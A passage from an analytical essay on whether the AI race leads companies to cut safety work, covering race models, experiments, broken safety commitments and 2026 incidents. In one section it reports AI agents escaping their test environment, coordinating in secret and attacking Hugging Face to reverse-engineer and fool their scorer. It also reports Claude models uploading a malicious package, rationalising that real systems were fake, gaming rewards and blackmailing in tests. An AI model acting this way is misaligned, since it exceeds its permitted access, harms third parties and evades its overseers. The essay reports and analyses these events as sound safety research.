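If the effective danger of racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and both expect to earn more that way than by keeping pace with safety. If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between these values, both racing and restraint are stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Even above the upper threshold, the leader may race on if safety is already far behind, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

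In the middle range, each firm would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race between states to build superintelligence a trust dilemma for a similar reason. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* instead compares the AGI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Trust alone won't help in that case, so somebody has to change the payoffs. Which description fits depends largely on how dangerous the players think the technology is. Executives who think a catastrophe very unlikely will race even if they trust each other completely.

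In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This is nearly the opposite of the 2013 result, in which ignorance was safest. Teams in the 2013 model choose once and can't respond to each other, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's can watch and retaliate. AI companies do respond to each other, so I expect openness about internal models to help more often than it hurts.

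### Does caution really slow a company down?

In most of these models, a company can make its AI safer only by giving up some of its speed or its lead. In practice, some precautions require neither sacrifice. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an early discussion of the 2013 model, pointed out that an AI has to be safe in some respects to work in the real world. Nobody will pay for a coding assistant that deletes their files. Customers also complain quickly. *Don't rely on a race to the top* cites a chief executive who promised on a Sunday that his company was "working on fixes asap".

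This fits the 2013 model if s = 0 stands for the level of safety that customers insist on anyway. Only precautions beyond that level set a company back in the race. They include checking whether an AI system behaves differently when nothing indicates that it is being monitored, which few customers can judge. Commercial pressure therefore pushes companies to fix the faults that users notice more than the ones that worry safety researchers.

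Liability could help with the rest. The 2013 model treats a disaster as equally bad for every team, whoever causes it. Suppose the company responsible also has to pay damages worth half the prize. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The follower could still win by choosing 0.6, but its expected payoff would be 0.6 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.4, the same as if it stayed behind. The risk of disaster falls from 60% to 20%, as much as it would if enmity halved. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court to make it pay.

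The evidence on reputation is limited. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's App Store charts days after it stood up to the Pentagon. That suggests some customers reward a company for its principles, though the dispute was about military use of its models and had little to do with slower development. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that all the laboratories "succumb to the incentives".

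In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a first-mover advantage can lead companies to launch too early, but that self-interest may also lead them to wait and learn from a rival's experience. A race to the bottom is more likely when the companies' systems are more alike.

### Can competition improve safety?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can spread good practice as well as bad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restates his idea of a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is workable and market forces push others to adopt it. His best example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a practice it was known for, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested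 in the practice.

If he is right, precautions attract talent, so a company that raises s also raises c and loses less of its position than the 2013 model implies. The mechanism is plausible because good AI researchers are scarce and many care about safety. But the account comes from an interested party and includes no figures.

CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls Anthropic's overall plan deeply flawed but thinks it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. But the change can be slow. *Don't rely on a race to the top* notes that Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did, and that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that every developer is safe enough.

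Cheap safety practices probably spread more easily than expensive ones. Publishing a policy costs a company little and may help it recruit. Holding back a finished model costs revenue, and rivals gain by not doing the same. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei cited a four-month delay to Mythos as an example. The delay may show that Anthropic will give up revenue for caution, but not that other developers will do so.

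Amodei also admits that the strategy has a tension. He writes that the leading company has the most influence over the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic could therefore raise its rivals' standards and still leave everyone less time to meet them. Amodei says that the Race to the Top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) argues that leaders of AI companies make roughly that excuse when they say they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors.

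### How people behave in races

Experiments give some idea of whether people act as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game about developing AI. In each round, a player chose either a safe move, which advanced them one step, or an unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe moves raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

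The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that attitudes to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the clearest pattern was that players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, was weaker and reached statistical significance in only one of the two fullest analyses. The setback affected only the player who took the risk, so the game left out the shared danger that is central to most of the models.

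Role-playing exercises have produced similar behaviour. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), the developers of the game Intelligence Rising found that players running technology firms usually ended up racing. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. However, the players may have behaved as they thought companies in a story about advanced AI would.

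### A measured case from biology

The strongest evidence that races lower quality comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure on objective measures of quality, such as resolution (how fine the detail is in the experimental data).

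Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein's structure would receive, using facts that scientists knew before they started work, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers on it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th. Those at the 90th percentile were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be the subject of a race between teams. Scientists finished their structures more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

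Hill and Stein tested whether the structures of important proteins are of poorer quality because those proteins are harder to study. Controlling for complexity made little difference. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, which the US government funds to map a wide variety of proteins and which care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of these groups' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. If difficulty explained the poor quality, the link between importance and low quality should have been equally strong for both kinds of scientist, but it was weaker in the structural-genomics groups.

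Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields, randomly varying how much competition the researchers believed a project faced. Those who expected more competition worked faster and made fewer quality checks. Together with the comparison between groups, this is good evidence that competition itself caused much of the harm.

Later teams redid many of the poor structures and recovered most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. If a rushed AI system caused a catastrophe, developers could not undo the harm by redoing the work. Rushed work might also be harder to detect in AI, because companies have no agreed measure of how safe a model is, whereas the biology archive scores every structure for quality.

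The comparison has other weaknesses. Structural biologists usually can't see how far their rivals have got, whereas AI companies watch each other's releases. A poor structure does little harm to the laboratory that publishes it, but a faulty model can drive away a company's customers, so AI developers have a reason to be careful that the biologists lacked.

However, an AI company that expects the winner to take nearly everything has a much stronger reason to cut corners than these scientists did. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), an earlier study of the same field, found that losing a race made a team only 2.6% less likely to publish. The scientists cut corners even though second place was still worth having.

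## Have AI companies cut safety work to move faster?

AI companies have no agreed measure of how safe a model is, so anyone who suspects them of cutting corners has to look for less direct evidence:

- A company breaks a promise about safety.
- Testers get less time with each model.
- A company relaxes its rules because of what its rivals do.
- Safety work gets a smaller share of staff, money or compute.
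- Investigators trace an accident to haste.

Managers also neglect safety because of office politics or poor judgement, so the evidence of a race is clearer when a company cites its rivals as the reason or investigators find that someone skipped a precaution to save time.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI disbanded it ten months later, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

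For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people who knew the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team. All said the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for more in between, but managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. One source said the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

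The shortfall is hard to measure because the promise was vague. One source said that OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the fourth year. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's actual share at 1–2% of compute. That is well below 5% a year, and is consistent with the promise only if most of the compute was due in the fourth year. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's stock of chips was growing and the percentages may not refer to the same total.

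When Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Goldman (2024) reports that he ended by urging OpenAI's staff to act "with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing". Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman.

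Leike blamed OpenAI's focus on products, which fits Hao's argument, but Kahn's sources also describe a political cause. In November 2023, Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to fire Sam Altman. Altman returned within days and Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its chips. Five sources said the chip shortage got worse after that, while another said it had existed from the start. Boardroom politics may explain part of the shortage, although the team needed a powerful advocate only because other parts of OpenAI wanted the same chips.

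Altman and Greg Brockman replied that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work as its models became more powerful. They wanted to concentrate on testing models under development rather than on theoretical methods for controlling much stronger ones. OpenAI moved the team's roughly 25 remaining members to other work inside the company, so the closure didn't remove that many people from safety research. But it ended the company's main effort on a problem OpenAI had said it couldn't solve, and it's the clearest case of an AI company failing to keep a safety promise.

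### Shorter tests

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the tests, who also said testing had fewer resources and was less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, but sometimes less than a week with later models. One current tester called this reckless and said the company should be getting more cautious.

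A short test can be good enough if computers run most of it, or if the new model differs little from one that testers already know. The complaints about resources and thoroughness are therefore more worrying than the number of days spent testing. Some researchers told the Financial Times that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson pointed to its updated Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks. The framework describes what OpenAI intends to test, but it doesn't show whether testers had enough time. Staff may not have known either. A former employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

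Companies have also released models before publishing the documents that describe their safety tests. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card, a short account of the model and its tests, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, its version of a model card, saying that the model was not a frontier model. When the document is late, outsiders can't use it to find gaps in the testing before people start using the model, though the delay doesn't prove that the tests were late.

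The timing suggests that competition played a part. OpenAI had no close rival when it tested GPT-4, but by 2025 it had several strong competitors and was releasing models more often. But its models and testing methods had also changed, and the reports rely mostly on accounts from anonymous staff.

### Rules that depend on rivals

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its safety requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the decision and check that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. The clause makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on those of its competitors, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has lowered any.

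Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping a unilateral commitment to pause development. The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which set out levels of model capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

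The policy gives competition as the main reason. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told Time magazine there was little sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

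In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) gives other reasons. Governments had moved slowly, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to meet. For example, RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic also found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

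That last difficulty supports Hao's case. Speed could do harm here even if nobody at Anthropic skipped a test, because models were improving faster than researchers could measure the danger.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. The policy's appendix sets out three cases, which apply mainly to models that could dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons or AI itself.

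| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

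The table has no row for a close rival with weak safeguards, the case in which a race is most dangerous. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case. It promises to delay only when it has a clear lead or when its rivals are already being careful. By August 2026, OpenAI's best public model was within the margin of error of Anthropic's, so the promise about a clear lead would have been hard to invoke.

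In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken a commitment, and that some now think no laboratory's safety commitments are worth much. He quotes a Wall Street Journal headline that Anthropic had dialled back its commitments. The newspaper attributed this to competitive pressure, an explanation he thinks is oversimplified but not wrong.

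In Anthropic's defence, it changed the rule openly and before reaching the higher levels, whose safeguards it had left largely undefined. Anthropic says it could have defined them in a way that made compliance easy, but that would have defeated the purpose. It also says the old policy led it to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and to switch on stricter safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. The new policy requires a public report on risks every three to six months, and in some cases an outside review.

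However, a promise to pause has little value unless the company keeps it when pausing becomes expensive. Anthropic kept the rule while it could meet the requirements at reasonable cost, and dropped it when it expected them to become much harder. It also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while reckless rivals carried on, had "not yet arisen", so it relaxed the rule because of what competitors might do. Anthropic's own account is the best evidence in the record that competition weakened a safety commitment. The company revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

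In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers cited the dropped pledge. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they may disagree about what a safe company would do.

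In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive says the company has tried to put caution before speed, but he accepts that more is needed and that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026). He writes that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless.

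Some of his staff are harsher. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September because he thought it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon's warning about the danger. But he said the company was trying its best, even without a plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Going by Hubinger's comment, Anthropic could be sincere about safety and still be moving faster than its safety research.

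### How much effort goes into safety

Companies rarely publish what share of their staff or compute goes to safety. The 1–2% figure for Superalignment covers one team at one company over less than a year. Amodei says Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising risks, but gives no number.

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that the number of papers on AI safety roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022 but still made up only about 2% of AI research. Those figures are old and include university research, so they are weak evidence of how companies have divided their budgets since the race intensified.

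Better figures would still depend on what counts as safety work. Reinforcement learning needs many training environments, which are tasks that can be scored automatically. If a flaw lets a model score well by cheating, engineers who fix it make the model both safer and more useful to customers. A company could count those engineers as safety staff or as ordinary developers, and that choice might double or halve the share of its work counted as safety.

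The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, grades AI companies on safety. Its December 2025 AI Safety Index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and every other company it graded a D or lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The grades suggest that companies near the front of the race can do better on safety than those behind them. They don't measure how much each company spends on safety, or whether it would do more safety work if it had fewer rivals.

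### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack flawed software. OpenAI hadn't told them to attack Hugging Face, and it didn't at first tell Hugging Face that its agents were responsible. OpenAI didn't know this itself until about a week after the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

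Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how the agents behaved (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a system meant for installing software, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but believed that an automated scorer would catch them. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

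OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes causes of the incident in both the models and the company. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

OpenAI also left out safeguards it already used elsewhere. Before the incident, its systems monitored the models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. In a later experiment, giving the model the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT cut its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

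OpenAI says it reduced the safeguards to find out what its models could do. That is a good reason to remove a filter that makes a model refuse to write an attack, but a poor reason to leave out a monitor, which could have watched the agents without affecting the measurement until they broke the rules.

OpenAI missed several warnings, too. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. Agents then overloaded the software system, and OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July. It rebuilt the system and resumed testing by 8 July. The people leading the response didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant, and within hours the agents had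 built another one.

Restarting a test so soon after a security incident looks hasty, but OpenAI blames poor communication and unclear rules about when to raise the alarm, and its account doesn't mention deadlines or competitors. A company with no rivals could make the same mistakes. Wijk and colleagues can't settle whether competition played a part. They spent six days at the company, concentrated on the week of the attack, and didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation or most of what happened during training.

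California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face hack. The state's attorney general said the company's poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He also accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

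OpenAI is right that it wasn't alone. Anthropic has described four incidents in which its Claude models entered real companies' systems during security tests. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but an outside partner had left the connection open by mistake when setting up the tests. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

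Anthropic at first treated these incidents mainly as operational failures. It later concluded that the models had also explained away evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. In September it reported finding no single root cause in Mythos 5's training for this biased reasoning.

Anthropic comes closest to describing haste in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an earlier post about its training methods. The company says that by spring it was producing training environments "faster than our systems could vet them". Automated checks flagged suspicious environments, but people had to judge each one, and faults were appearing faster than staff could fix them. Reviewers also wrongly dismissed some warnings as false alarms. When Anthropic stopped to inspect the environments, it found problems in more than 10% of those it was using.

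Anthropic tested the effect of such faults by training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while models without that training behaved much better. Anthropic therefore suspects that faulty environments contributed to the real incidents.

The evidence for that link is mixed, though. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records but no increase during training, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. The company did produce environments too quickly to check them properly, but its investigations don't show that this caused the break-ins, or that it rushed because it feared a particular rival.

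METR wants independent investigators to look for root causes after incidents like these. The Decoder reports that they would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the company's fixes would work, and that this could take weeks or months. Anthropic has given METR at least eight weeks to study the Claude incidents. To find out whether haste was a cause, investigators would also need project schedules, requests for more time and managers' replies.

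### When companies slowed down

Companies have also given up speed for safety. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. OpenAI also moved staff to security and alignment and briefly delayed the release of its next model, Astra. Even a short pause in training is expensive, because the company still pays for chips and researchers it is using less.

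Anthropic made some of its sacrifices before any public scandal. In February 2026, it discarded three days of training on Mythos after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month so that staff could repair them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Anthropic says that by early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. This large, temporary increase in effort came on top of the four-month delay to Mythos that Amodei has cited.

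These decisions are hard to reconcile with the claim that companies always put speed first. They better fit the weaker claim that companies accept delays once they find a serious problem, but don't always spend enough on looking for one. The 150 engineers also protected Anthropic's own secrets, which a company in a race would want to do anyway.

Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes its models for anyone to download, gave up some performance to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Removing the material early makes particular sense for a downloadable model, since users can strip out safeguards added later.

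The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so Moonshot kept about five-sixths of the improvement. It accepted a lower score than it could have had, but still released a model that was far better at hacking than the one before. Optimists can cite this as a case of a company outside the leading three choosing caution without being forced to, though Moonshot arguably gave up fairly little and left most of the danger in place.

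### Why nobody knows what would have happened without a race

To measure how much safety work the race has displaced, researchers would need to compare frontier developers that are racing with one that isn't. Hill and Stein could compare ordinary biologists with government-funded groups that cared less about publishing first. AI has no such comparison group, because universities and nonprofits don't train frontier models, and every company that does has rivals.

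Comparing a company with its own past doesn't isolate the effect of the race. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for longer than later models, but in the meantime it also gained customers, staff, better testing tools and more capable models. It made the Superalignment promise in 2023, when competition was already intense, so competition may have encouraged OpenAI both to make the promise and to break it.

Without a race, there might have been fewer safety researchers, because competition brought in much of the money that pays them and public alarm about fast progress probably drew some of them to the subject. But they would have had more time. Fifty researchers working for five years provide as much labour as 250 working for one year, and they have more time to run experiments that depend on the results of earlier ones.

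Internal records could at least show what managers decided and why. State attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios. If those documents show that a manager refused a longer test because Anthropic was about to release a model, they would be far better evidence of the race's effects than anything now public. They still couldn't show how long the test would have lasted if Anthropic hadn't existed.

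## Can safety research advance without faster AI progress?

Extra time helps safety researchers only if they have something useful to study. Amodei thinks they had very little in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He writes that slowing down to work on their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

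Pachocki makes a similar case from OpenAI's history. He says concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress", and gives two examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers reward it for the kind people prefer, was key to training the first AI assistants. Chain-of-thought monitoring became possible once developers built models that reason in writing.

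Monitoring a model's reasoning is a better example than human feedback of safety research that depended on AI progress, because it wasn't possible until models wrote their reasoning down. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had already used human feedback in 2017 to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games, before the large language models that made the method famous.

OpenAI wrote in its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. It added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase, which is a harder standard than making progress on both.

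### Which models do safety researchers need?

The argument can mean any of three things:

- Safety researchers need capable models.
- They need the newest models.
- They need the next models soon.

Amodei's comparison with bacteria supports only the claim about capable models. Someone could accept it and still want researchers to spend three years studying the models of 2026 before anyone builds better ones. Biologists also learned much about human genes from bacteria, so the comparison is a weaker argument against studying small models than he intends. In a 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that AI was ahead of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Slower early progress in AI might have narrowed that gap, at least if findings from small models carry over to large ones.

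Anthropic's own research shows that safety research doesn't always need the newest models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to stop Claude from blackmailing people in fictional tests. They published in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, but ran most of their experiments on the older Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Using older models was an advantage because Anthropic had pretrained both before it published the blackmail scenario, so neither could have learned to recognise the test from its pretraining data.

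Newer models are more useful for finding faults. Anthropic discovered the blackmail problem in the Claude 4 family when those were its best models. The company's alignment training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, which was enough for a chatbot but not for an agent that uses tools. Researchers who had only chatbots to study could easily have missed this gap.

Needing new models to study doesn't mean that safety researchers need them soon. Delaying a model delays both its faults and their discovery. Suppose each new generation of models has one new kind of failure, which researchers need a year to understand and fix. They can keep up if a generation arrives every twelve months, but they fall one failure further behind each year if one arrives every six months. Amodei and Pachocki both want slower progress, so neither thinks the value of studying capable models justifies a race.

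### AI as a defence and as a researcher

Speed matters more when people need AI as a tool for defence. Pachocki says the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is defence against dangers from other AI. He expects to need powerful, aligned systems to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protections. Amodei also expects AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

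How fast defenders need to move depends on how fast attackers move. If every developer slowed down equally, defenders would lose nothing, but if one careful company stopped for a year while others continued, attackers could end up using models as good as its own. Some of the most urgent work doesn't require a new model. Pachocki describes a "narrow window" in which to use the best available models to secure critical systems. He also warns against letting defence become an excuse for recklessness.

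Pachocki wants AI to help with the research too. The field has no satisfactory theory of how models apply what they learned in training to new situations, and he thinks it is unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI. OpenAI therefore plans to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. But Mowshowitz points out that an automated alignment researcher looks technically very similar to an AI that improves AI. A company that had one would have to decide how much of the AI's time to spend on safety, and competition would push the company to spend more of that time on capabilities.

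### Does moving early prevent a sudden jump?

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI gave another safety argument for moving early. It said many of its staff thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. One reason was that an early start would leave less "compute overhang", the gap between the computing power that exists and the amount developers use in their largest training runs.

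Suppose the largest training run uses 1% of the world's suitable chips when someone discovers how to build AGI. A developer with enough money could then train a model with up to 100 times as much compute, and capabilities might jump before anyone had time to adapt. If the largest run already uses half the chips, the next one can use at most twice as much compute.

A forum post, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, lists further conditions the argument depends on. The overhang must be smaller now than it would be later, and a month of preparation while AI is improving rapidly must be more useful than a month beforehand. The benefit of slower improvement must also outweigh the harm of having less time before AGI. According to the post, a ban on large training runs would increase the overhang. For example, if the stock of chips tripled every year during a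 two-year ban, the first run after the ban could be nine times as large as the last run before it.

Gradual increases after a pause would prevent such a jump. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the compute they use for new models.

The later build-up of computing power fits the argument poorly. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* noted in 2023 that training an AI system still cost far less than building the Hubble Space Telescope, which left a lot of room for growth. An early start could use up that room only if the supply of chips didn't grow in response. But OpenAI's decision to scale led it to seek far more chips, and that demand gives manufacturers a reason to make more, so racing adds to the supply as well as using it.

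Developers also have their own reserve of compute. Economists have estimated that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If so, the company could in principle have done a training run up to ten times as large by giving up its experiments. It could also use the same chips to run many AI systems as researchers.

The record on gradual progress is better for OpenAI, at least until 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reported that the company no longer expected AGI to arrive suddenly and now saw its development as a series of steady improvements. People who wanted an early start had hoped for roughly this, although nobody can tell whether a later start would have brought a jump. But Amodei says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. If he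 is right, the fast phase has begun, and developers have far more chips than they would have had without the race.

An early start also makes sense only if companies slow down when it matters. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared OpenAI's 2023 statement to a hypothetical one from ExxonMobil, promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

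### Do more capable models become safer by themselves?

If models became safer as they became more capable, faster progress would improve safety without much separate research. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this with 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks into one score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. Then they measured how closely the models' ranking on that score matched their ranking on various safety benchmarks. In the table, a positive figure means more capable models tended to do better on the safety test.

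| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising ethical considerations | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −50% |
| Not just repeating the answer a user wants | −67% |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark with an 82% correlation with capability is hard to distinguish from another capability test. A company that trained a larger model could report its higher score as progress on safety, which is what Ren and colleagues mean by safetywashing. More capable models scored higher on tests of ethical knowledge but were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. These models are old, and the correlations don't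 show what dedicated safety training could achieve.

Researchers have since found another problem, that benchmarks for the same safety property often disagree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to test the same capability ranked models in similar ways. But when benchmarks were meant to test the same safety property (refusing harmful requests, detecting unsafe content or avoiding bias), the correlation between their rankings was frequently close to zero or negative. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) cites a check of 12 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents that also found little agreement. A company can therefore choose a test that makes its model look safe.

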